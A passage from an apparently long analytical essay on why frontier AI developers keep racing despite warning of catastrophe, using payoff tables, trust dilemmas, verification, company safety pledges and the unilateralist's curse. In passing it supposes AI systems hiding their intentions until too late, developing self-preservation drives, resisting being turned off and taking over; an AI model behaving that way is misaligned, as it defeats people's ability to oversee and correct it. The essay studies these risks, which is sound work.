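If Amodei is also right that authoritarian states might otherwise build AI first, refusing to build is much worse than keeping the world as it is, which raises G and lowers L. Someone who cared less about which governments were strongest would have a lower threshold even if he agreed with Amodei about everything else.

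Developers rarely cite money as a reason for risking a catastrophe, though they need revenue and investors to pay for training. Amodei treats commercial incentives as a danger because they can start a race to the bottom on safety. He says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, money is not all that matters to the company, but we can't tell from his claim how much money it would give up.

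Developers may also want a place in history, though critics bring up this motive more readily than the developers do. Bostrom notes in passing that people who take part in a successful launch might win "disproportionate profits and glory". Häggström thinks glory and ambition probably drive Amodei more than commercial incentives do. His evidence is the ending of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he reads as written by a man who sees himself as a superhero leading humanity to a glorious future. This is weak evidence of Amodei's motives, and Häggström had earlier called such speculation "fraught and potentially uncharitable".

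Musk has a more unusual stake, because he wants to be alive to see what AI does even if it turns out badly. Most of the other benefits arrive only if AI goes well, but Musk would get to watch either way. If watching is worth W to him, success is worth G + W and catastrophe is a loss of L − W, so the highest risk he would accept rises to (G + W)/(G + L). With G = 1 and L = 20, a W of 2 would raise it from 4.8 to 14.3 per cent. He would then build at a risk of 10 per cent, which he would otherwise have rejected.

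One remark at a product launch is weak evidence, and Musk may have been expressing resignation more than a preference. But curiosity does motivate people, and those who have spent their careers trying to build a thinking machine presumably have more of it than most.

### Private stakes and moral stakes

Some of these stakes are private, such as wealth, fame, a longer life and the chance to see what happens. Others are moral, because they affect everyone. Cures can be both, since someone who has had cancer may want a cure for themselves and for strangers.

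A developer who considers only his private stakes will usually accept more risk. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. Including the 10 million billion people who might live on Earth in future raises the figure to 10 billion. A purely selfish developer counts only the one-in-a-million chance of his own death, and he may expect to get very rich if the gamble succeeds.

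In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) reached a similar conclusion. He found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept an even higher risk. He also drew the worrying conclusion that spreading AI safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely, because a technique could lower the risk to a level that a selfish developer would accept but humanity should not.

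Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi driver who wants to jump over a rising drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver and his passengers could agree on the risk and would all die in the same crash, but the driver might hate waiting more than they do. The driver asks his passengers for permission, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be risking.

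Moral stakes can also make people less cautious. Someone who thinks constantly about the 170,000 people who die each day may want to go faster than someone who only wants to get rich. A leader sincerely trying to save the world could therefore accept a risk that a more selfish person would refuse.

### How well this explains what they did

The developers' stated values may not be their real ones. A chief executive who wanted only money and fame would still talk about curing cancer, because it sounds better, and he might even believe that this was his motive. Häggström points out that intelligence doesn't reliably protect people from motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards the conclusion they want.

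This objection is weaker than it seems. If the talk of cures is a cover for ambition, the developers still want something that other people don't, and only the content of G changes. The objection is more serious if ambition has distorted the leaders' beliefs. Leaders who want to build AI may convince themselves that the risk is small, and then they no longer agree with the people who would stop.

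Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of what developers want than essays are, so the paused training and stock listings of late 2026 are worth watching. Musk has called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but xAI released Grok 4 without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Publishing a report would have cost little compared with training the model. Musk may have thought that such reports do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but leaving them out doesn't suggest that avoiding one was his overriding aim.

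Anthropic's private and moral stakes are harder to tell apart because the same choices mostly serve both. Being ahead helps Amodei's race to the top, and it also brings in money and prestige. To find out which stakes he cares about more, we would have to see what Anthropic did when leading the field was good for the company but, as he agreed, bad for the world.

We can also explain any choice too easily after the fact by supposing that the person valued the prize enough. If a lone decision-maker believes the risk is 25 per cent and builds anyway, we can infer that his G is more than a third of his L. But we can't use that inference as evidence that his values caused the choice, so we would need to learn what he values in some other way.

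People can sign the same warning and still have very different values. Hinton and the heads of three frontier developers all signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but it didn't commit anyone to slowing down. Two people can also agree that L is enormous while only one of them thinks G is enormous too.

A bigger problem for this explanation is that the companies act alike. Amodei talks about disease, Musk wants to see what happens, and Zuckerberg writes about what superintelligence could do for individuals, yet all three are building it. If values determined their choices, we might expect such different people to choose differently.

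The developers may all be building AI because of who ends up running an AI company. Amodei writes that he was haunted early on by the question of whether to work in the field. People who answered no are not chief executives of frontier developers. Anyone who thought the risk was well above what they would accept had good reason to stay out or leave, so the people who remain would all be builders, however varied their motives. But I would expect the same pattern if the field had kept the people who thought the risk was low.

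Häggström and Amodei are not a clean example either. They may well want different things, but they also disagree about whether building carefully makes people safer, which no choice of G and L can settle. Amodei rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks careful developers can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic can make the total risk lower than it would be without the company. Häggström thinks the companies' safety tests fundamentally don't work.

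Amodei wants the companies to coordinate so that they can take more time over safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He seems willing to slow Anthropic down somewhat if its rivals slow down too. If his stakes were enough to keep him racing, he would have little reason to care what his rivals did.

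## Second explanation: the developers cannot rely on one another to stop

Amodei's interest in what his rivals do makes sense if he would slow down if they did but doesn't expect them to. Other developers may be in the same position. They could all agree about the danger and prefer a general slowdown, yet keep racing because none of them is sure enough that the rest would stop.

This would explain why people with such different aims behave alike, since any of them who stopped would leave the same competitors racing. Many people in the industry describe the problem this way. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a 2026 petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. According to Axios, they acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure".

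Axios called the AI race a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows down, but any lab that slows down alone risks defeat. Both conditions also hold in a trust dilemma, so they don't show whether a developer would still race if all its rivals had stopped.

### How much assurance is enough

Suppose a developer has one serious rival. The table gives invented payoffs for the developer, and the rival's payoffs follow the same pattern.

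| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Developer races | 3 | 1 |

The developer likes mutual restraint best. If it races while its rival holds back, it wins customers but lives with a more dangerous technology, so its payoff is 3. If both race, its payoff is only 1, which is still better than holding back while the rival races.

Let q be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), or 1 + 2q. Holding back is better when 4q is greater than 1 + 2q, so q must be above one half. A developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to hold back should hold back too, but one that puts the chance at 40 per cent should race, even though it would prefer that neither raced.

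Now change the 3 to a 5, so that the developer values winning alone more than mutual restraint. Racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which beats restraint by exactly 1 whatever q is. The trust dilemma has become a prisoner's dilemma, and no evidence about the rival's plans would persuade the developer to stop. A change in stakes alone is enough to do this. (A developer who came to think that racing was less dangerous might also raise the 3 to a 5, so a change in beliefs can have the same effect.)

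### Why a race between states may be a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that a race between states to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They take their premises from people who want the United States to race, who believe that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

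If those premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in front. A superintelligent system might be able to disable a rival's nuclear weapons, so China would have reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the Americans finished building one. Secrecy wouldn't solve this, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the research.

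A system that outclassed every army and every other AI would also have to improve very fast, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. If people lost control of it, no army could stop it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign enemies, and American democracy might not survive.

In one of the paper's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligent system if it builds one. If it doesn't, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will, which it considers just as disastrous as losing control. It therefore builds. If it were sure that China wouldn't, it would be choosing between a 10 per cent chance of disaster and none, and it would stop. With the same fear of AI, the same government could build or stop depending on what it expected China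 to do.

In their table of payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (These figures make a trust dilemma only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.) By the same calculation as before, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification (any way to check that the other side is keeping to an agreement) could work even if it were far from perfect.

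Imperfect checks can also help when the threshold is as high as one half. Suppose a developer thinks its rival is only 40 per cent likely to be holding back, and that monitoring would catch a secret training run 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the monitoring finds nothing, the chance that the rival is holding back rises to 69 per cent (0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3)), which is enough for the developer to hold back too.

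Katzke and Futerman are probably too optimistic about how little assurance states would need. They write that the required confidence falls as the gap between mutual restraint and a mutual race widens, but it depends on the gap between mutual restraint and racing alone. If mutual restraint were worth 100 and racing alone 99, with the other payoffs unchanged, the required confidence would again be one half. They also suggest that states might need little verification if they knew each other to be rational. But a mutual race is an equilibrium between rational states too, so a state can't predict what its rival will do just from knowing that it is rational.

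The argument applies only partly to companies. Losing control of AI would hurt a company's leaders as much as anyone, but a company can't bomb a rival's data centres, as a state could, and a company that raced alone could win an enormous market. It might therefore gain more by racing alone than by mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma partly because they assume that states want to survive more than they want to win. A government that wanted dominance in AI for its own sake, as the White House's 2025 plan suggests the US does, could instead be in a prisoner's dilemma.

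The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to reassure one side often exposes the other's secrets. Katzke and Futerman think an agreement on superintelligence could mostly avoid this problem, because building it would require the largest data centres, which are easy to see, and the rest of the economy wouldn't depend on it yet. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

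AI companies are hard to monitor. They use data centres both to train new models and to serve customers, and an inspector who could tell which was happening might also learn trade secrets. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic regards training runs as easier to conceal than missile silos. A company that had agreed to pause might therefore be tempted to keep training in secret.

### Pledges that depend on what rivals do

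In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first, because it worried that a late race could leave no time for safety. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In a later post about planning for AGI, OpenAI cited the clause as one way it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome.

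OpenAI's promise to step aside would have taken some pressure off whichever developer was in front. But OpenAI would have decided for itself whether the leader was careful enough, and if it distrusted its rivals, it could always have decided that none of them was. The charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the cutting edge, so it would have had to compete hard until it stepped aside. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer included the promise, according to Euronews (2026), although the charter was still on its website in June.

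OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company relax the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI wrote "we may adjust our requirements" in its public summary, and Fortune (2025) reported that the line drew criticism.

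This makes some sense, because once a dangerous model is available, another with better safeguards may add little risk. But if every developer followed the same rule, the others would need to be only slightly more careful than the least careful one.

Anthropic changed its position more. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it could keep the risk acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each developer lead to a bad result for all. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor,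 an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic still promises to delay development of extremely capable models if it is clearly in the lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case and its own precautions are weaker than theirs. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold. Neither promise covers a close race against rivals whose safety Anthropic can't judge, which is when developers most need assurance about one another.

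The old pledge was weaker than it looked because it always had an escape clause, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let the company lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

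Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards, which it could relax if its rivals didn't match them. Under the 2026 version, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead. In a trust dilemma, the starting point can decide the outcome, because two developers who copy each other will keep doing what they both did at the start, whether that was holding back or racing.

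Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also think the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that its models had become dangerous, since admitting the danger could trigger a costly pause. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

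Competition was only one reason for the change. Anthropic (2026) also wrote that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act. It cited a RAND report that described the strictest level of security against theft as "currently not possible". We can't tell how much of the retreat was due to competition. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it was still free to pause whenever it thought it should, but that doesn't assure its rivals that it will.

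In June, Anthropic came closer to saying what it would do if it could trust other developers, when it called for a way to coordinate a pause. *When AI builds itself* proposes systems for verifying that other developers have slowed down and that nobody is using the pause to get ahead in secret. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote it, expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if such systems existed. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, they thought a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. They did not promise that Anthropic would stop alone, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* noted.

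A developer in a trust dilemma would say this, but it is easy to say while the systems don't exist. Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing the week before, and Fortune (2026) reported that some observers suspected the company of stirring up hype. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also call for a pause, hoping to cheat while its rivals complied. Agreeing to embedded evaluators (outside inspectors who work within the company) would be better evidence of a trust dilemma, because it would make cheating harder.

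### Distrust among the founders

Some of the mistrust is personal and much older than these policies. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through Musk's lawsuit, Altman wrote that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

Two years later OpenAI's founders were arguing over who would control a planned for-profit company. Ilya Sutskever, one of the founders, wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. He said that OpenAI was meant to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk feared Hassabis might create, so giving Musk the power to become a dictator himself would be a bad idea. He also said that he and Brockman hadn't been able to fully trust Altman's judgement, because they didn't understand why Altman cared so much about being chief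 executive.

They were colleagues at the same nonprofit then, not yet competitors, and they shared a fear of what Google might do, but they still couldn't agree on whom to trust with AGI. Lawyers chose these emails to help win a case, though, and people's opinions of each other can change in nine years.

In April 2026, Altman was still worried about who would control AGI. According to Euronews, he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that makes people do crazy things, and that the only solution was to share the technology widely so that no one has the ring. Sharing it might prevent a dictatorship, but this solution gives OpenAI a reason to keep building AI.

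Fear of what a rival would do if it won makes restraint harder to justify. Suppose being overtaken by a particular rival is worth −3 to a developer instead of 0. In the first table, the developer would then need to be more than 80 per cent sure that the rival would hold back, up from 50 per cent, for holding back to be worthwhile. It would probably also think such a rival was less likely to keep its word.

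### Why the leaders don't just agree to stop

It can seem strange that so few people find it so hard to coordinate a pause. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk are powerful and good at getting what they want, and some of them have worked together. Hassabis has been a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. They could afford plenty of inspectors. If they all wanted to pause, they could surely have made more progress towards it, so perhaps they don't want it very much.

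One reply is that developers would struggle to tell whether anyone was breaking an agreement to stop. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in 2026, five days after releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI revealed that it had a more powerful model it hadn't released. Anyone who had judged OpenAI's progress by its products would have underestimated it. The leading developers could let inspectors examine their unreleased models, but they would first have to agree on what the inspectors could see.

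The four also can't make commitments on China's behalf. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States couldn't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", Axios reported. If Beijing thinks the same about Washington, both could be stuck in a race that neither wants. But while American companies are ahead, they could slow down together and still stay ahead of China, provided the delay is shorter than their lead. They have less and less room to do this, because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up.

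New companies make the problem harder too. OpenAI remarked on the growing number of frontier labs in 2025, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety policies like Anthropic's. Suppose one company that kept racing would ruin a pause, and each rival independently has a 90 per cent chance of pausing. The chance that all of them pause is 73 per cent with three rivals but 48 per cent with seven, which is below the threshold in the first table. A pause would also give outsiders time to catch up, and employees who disliked it could leave and start another company.

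Investors are another obstacle. Fortune wrote that the companies were unlikely to agree to a coordinated pause because three of the main labs were approaching stock listings. But a chief executive who keeps racing to please investors is worried about what he would lose by stopping, so he might continue even if he could trust his rivals to stop.

A private agreement to pause might also be illegal. American competition law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output, and safety concerns may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that competing on price would lead to unsafe work. Companies that want to pause might therefore need the government's help.

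Developers are generally free to lobby together for government help, and some have asked for it. According to Axios, Altman said he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of "Pacing the Frontier". But Axios also reported that Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals in several states for mandatory outside audits. A company that wanted to slow down but couldn't trust its rivals should want someone to audit them. OpenAI may have objected to the details or preferred a national law, but its opposition is easier to understand if distrust of its rivals wasn't the only thing that kept it racing.

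## Third explanation: the developers agree less than they seem to

OpenAI's leaders may also have resisted outside audits because they believe their company is already careful enough. If the leaders of every AI company believe this about their own company, they agree that AI is dangerous but disagree about whose AI is dangerous. We can then learn little from their conduct about agents who do share the same beliefs.

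A single p(doom) doesn't show how high a leader thinks the risk would be if his company kept building AI, if it stopped, or if everyone slowed down together.

### How two people can both say 20 per cent

A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that something else happens. A person's overall estimate of the chance of catastrophe is an average of their conditional estimates, weighted by how likely they think each condition is.

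Suppose the leaders of two companies each consider four possible futures and think them equally likely. The table gives invented figures for the risk of catastrophe in each future.

| What happens | First leader | Second leader |
|---|---|---|
| My company and its rivals keep building | 15% | 30% |
| My company stops and its rivals keep building | 30% | 20% |
| Every company slows down by a year | 5% | 25% |
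| Every company stops for ten years | 30% | 5% |
| Average | 20% | 20% |

The first leader thinks his company makes the whole field more careful. He also thinks a one-year pause would be long enough to finish the safety work, but that during a ten-year pause some government would build AI badly and in secret. The second leader thinks her company mostly makes its rivals hurry, and that a year is too short to solve anything.

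Suppose both developers want only to prevent a catastrophe. If their rivals will keep building, he should build too and she should stop. If they could choose for everyone, he would slow the field by a year and she would stop it for ten. A treaty that guaranteed the ten-year stop would raise his overall estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 30 per cent and lower hers to 5 per cent.

People who agree about the technology can also give different overall estimates of the risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, put the risk of AI taking over at 7 per cent if people make a very large effort to prevent it, and at 75 per cent if hardly anyone does. Someone who accepted both figures, and thought the large effort 80 per cent likely and the minimal one 20 per cent likely, would report an overall risk of 21 per cent. Someone who reversed those odds would report 61 per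 cent, although the two would disagree only about the political question of how much effort people will make.

Rival leaders who each trust only their own company can also give the same estimate of the risk. Suppose each puts it at 10 per cent if his own company builds superintelligence first and 30 per cent if the other does. If they think the race is even, both will say 20 per cent, though they disagree about which company is safer.

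### Whether the right choices can make the risk very small

In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argued that the risk depends on what developers do rather than on chance. Whether criminals can use a model for a cyberattack depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Whether people lose control of it depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back if something looks wrong. He also expects carefully built AI to help defend against carelessly built AI.

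His view that the right choices can make the risk very small is compatible with the 25 per cent he had given a year earlier, if that figure allowed for people making the wrong choices. But a leader who expects to make the right choices may feel that the smaller risk applies to him.

Amodei also thinks Anthropic improves its rivals' choices. When new recruits say they joined because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. This could plausibly lower the risk from models that Anthropic didn't build. But he concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

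Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, doubts in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a good trade. He thinks Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers even the top "woefully inadequate". He likes the recruitment tactic and mostly accepts that it works, so he and Amodei disagree about whether its benefits outweigh the harm of a faster race.

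Lifland wants a deal with China because he thinks making the risk very small would take far more time than America's lead allows. He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, even if AI speeds up their work. If negotiations failed and Beijing seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race.

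Much of this disagreement is about how quickly extra time lowers the risk. Suppose, again with invented figures, that everyone starts from a risk of 25 per cent. If safety work halves the risk every six months, a two-year delay brings it below 2 per cent, and a country with a two-year lead can do that alone. If halving it takes five years, the same delay only lowers it to 19 per cent, and getting below 2 per cent takes about 18 years. No country could count on staying ahead for that long, so people who expected the slower rate would want a deal with China however much they wanted America to win.

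In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) argues that slowing down a little achieves almost nothing. Amodei describes a treacherous stretch of a journey that people can navigate safely if they slow down enough. Häggström instead imagines a car near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that the driver has no idea where the edge is, and thinks the driver has to stop. He had originally compared Amodei's proposal to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h, but changed the 50 to 85 after reading the delays Anthropic was offering.

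The right picture depends on whether people will get a warning before a catastrophe. If dangerous models misbehave in small ways first, a slower developer has more time to notice and fix the problem. The cyberattack that alarmed Amodei was a warning of this kind, which supports his view. But a more capable system might hide its intentions until it was too late.

Lifland, Mowshowitz and Häggström don't run frontier developers, so their disputes with Amodei can't show that his rivals disagree with him. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Altman, Musk and Hassabis all expressed support for Amodei's September call to slow down. But they could support it without agreeing on how long a slowdown should last or how much safer it would make anyone.

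### What 111 experts agreed on

AI researchers in general seem to agree on a broad warning but disagree about much of the reasoning behind it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, read a short article about AI, and rated the statements again. They also reported how well they knew various technical terms and how soon they wanted people to build AGI.

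Before the reading, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless different people answered the two questions, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. A person who holds both views could sign a warning about catastrophe while thinking that most such warnings go too far.

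Field found two clusters of views among experts. Some saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think future systems would have no goals of their own and that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, and they wanted AGI sooner. Others saw AI as an uncontrollable agent, expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and took catastrophic risks more seriously. These clusters are only tendencies, since Field counted a correlation as weak as 0.25 as a link between two beliefs.

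According to Field, many sceptics may not know the arguments. Among people who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15 per cent thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. But people already worried about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary, and the articles barely changed anyone's mind. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence" correlated only weakly (−0.23) with thinking the risks overstated, accounting for about 5 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

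The sample was small and perhaps unrepresentative. Only about a tenth of the people Field emailed responded, and 87 of them reached the final third of the survey. The sample included 18 people from industry and 10 safety researchers. Field asked about agreement with statements, so we can't tell whether people with the same p(doom) had different conditional estimates. The results are better evidence about the researchers that developers hire than about the leaders who decide whether to race.

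### Whether the warnings are sincere

A more cynical possibility is that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. If so, the developers don't share even a vague belief that AI is dangerous, and they race because they see little reason not to.

Warnings can help to sell AI. The communication professor Michael Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a technology capable of wiping out civilisation should also be able to handle your work emails. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, an opinion column from April 2026, gives the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI held back in 2019 because it was supposedly too dangerous. OpenAI later released it, and the main result was more curiosity about what the company was building. The column compares this with Anthropic's handling of Mythos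 as that company prepared to sell shares to the public.

Warnings might also help the leading companies get rules that keep competitors out, a form of regulatory capture. Alberto reports that China's Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, thought some of the bill's provisions were good but that it made it far too hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system. Mowshowitz reprinted his complaints in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Amodei has since written that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, which counts against the idea that he is trying to escape regulation.

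In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) rejects both suspicions. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. Over half of them saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, so people with nothing to sell are worried too.

Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, when he didn't work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, Amodei talked on a podcast about getting AI organisations to cooperate. He hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. This is one person's memory of an old meeting, but it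 suggests that Amodei was worried about a race long before he could profit from saying so. He and Brockman both now warn about superintelligence, but they may never have meant quite the same thing.

Some people have risked or given up a lot of money for their beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Their choices are good evidence of what people who leave believe, but the leaders who stayed haven't made that sacrifice.

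As evidence of sincerity, Amodei lists costly decisions that Anthropic has made, such as delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to Chinese-owned companies and giving 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund. He acknowledges that someone could find an ulterior motive for each. Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

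Alexander makes a good case that Amodei, at least, did not invent the danger to sell a product. This is compatible with Serazio's view that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising, "intentional or not". Even a sincere leader might believe the danger comes mainly from other companies.

### When interests shape beliefs

It would be very convenient for the head of an AI company to believe that careful work and a moderate amount of caution can make the risk acceptable. Mowshowitz writes that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

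The strategy depends on the belief, but either could have come first. Amodei says he concluded that the risk depends on people's choices, and that this led to the founding of Anthropic. A biased person could say the same and believe it. If Amodei changed his mind now, he would have to tell thousands of employees and investors that their company shouldn't do what it was set up to do, so he has a strong incentive not to notice evidence against his belief.

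One of Anthropic's beliefs looks especially convenient for the company. According to Calvin's list, Anthropic commented in the autumn of 2026 that "you can't do safety from second place", which would make winning a moral duty. Yet in November Amodei wrote that his race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though less powerfully.

Lifland doesn't trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work accurately in the public interest. He would rather let the government block dangerous models, although he expects it to face many contested judgement calls. Field's results are compatible with Lifland's suspicion. Experts who wanted AGI soon were more likely to think that people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, while those who never wanted it mostly disagreed. The first group's desire for AGI may have caused their optimism, but it could just as easily have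 resulted from it.

Some people who have left the companies are much more pessimistic than Amodei. Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 per cent. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, later gave a 50 per cent chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. Perhaps they saw the danger more clearly once their jobs no longer depended on playing it down. But pessimists are more likely to resign, so to separate the two causes we would need to know what these people thought before they left.

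Motivated belief is a problem for the standard theory of choice, which treats an agent's probabilities and desires as separate inputs. Suppose two leaders would both accept a risk of up to 10 per cent, and both see evidence that points to 12 per cent. One would lose nothing by stopping, reads the evidence correctly and stops. The other would lose his company, persuades himself that the risk is 8 per cent, and builds. They do disagree about the facts, but only because one of them has more to lose, so the first and third explanations would both be true.

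Giving the second leader more evidence might not help much, because he would interpret it in his own favour too. Paying him to stop, or letting someone else judge whether his model was safe, might work better.

### Good intentions and different estimates

Developers could still race too much even if they were all unbiased and wanted only what was best for the world. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group in which each person can take an action that affects everyone, and does so if he thinks it would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the action's value and others will underestimate it. One overestimate is enough for the action to happen, so well-meaning groups act too often, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse.

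In their model, an action has a true value V, and each of N people estimates it with an independent random error. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x, the chance that at least one person mistakenly thinks a harmful action is good is 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One person has a 16 per cent chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one person makes it is about 50 per cent with four people and 87 per cent with twelve.

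The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce a chain reaction, and at first he vowed to tell no one. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and prompted Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. He wanted to protect people, and his decision depended on what he thought a rival was doing, much as Amodei's depends partly on what authoritarian states might do.

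Bostrom and colleagues suggest that someone in this position should ask what the action would be worth if he were the most optimistic person in the group. If actions are as likely to be good as bad, and their true values are spread as widely as the errors, each person in a group of two should act only when his estimate is above 0.54, and each person in a group of four only when it is above 1. The group could vote instead. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to halt research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety.

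*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* shows that the curse is worst for naive people who learn nothing from what others do. If you notice that everyone else who could have acted has held back, you have a reason to reconsider. But AI developers mostly see other people building, which may reassure them when it shouldn't. People who thought AI too dangerous to build never started companies, so they are easy to overlook. They would also have no say in a vote among frontier developers, and Bostrom and colleagues recognise that excluding such people could skew the result.

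Another objection, in *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, is that history doesn't support so much deference. Bostrom and colleagues concede that mavericks have often brought about progress their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for instance, leaked the Pentagon Papers when most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons. History is also a poor guide to extinction risk, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

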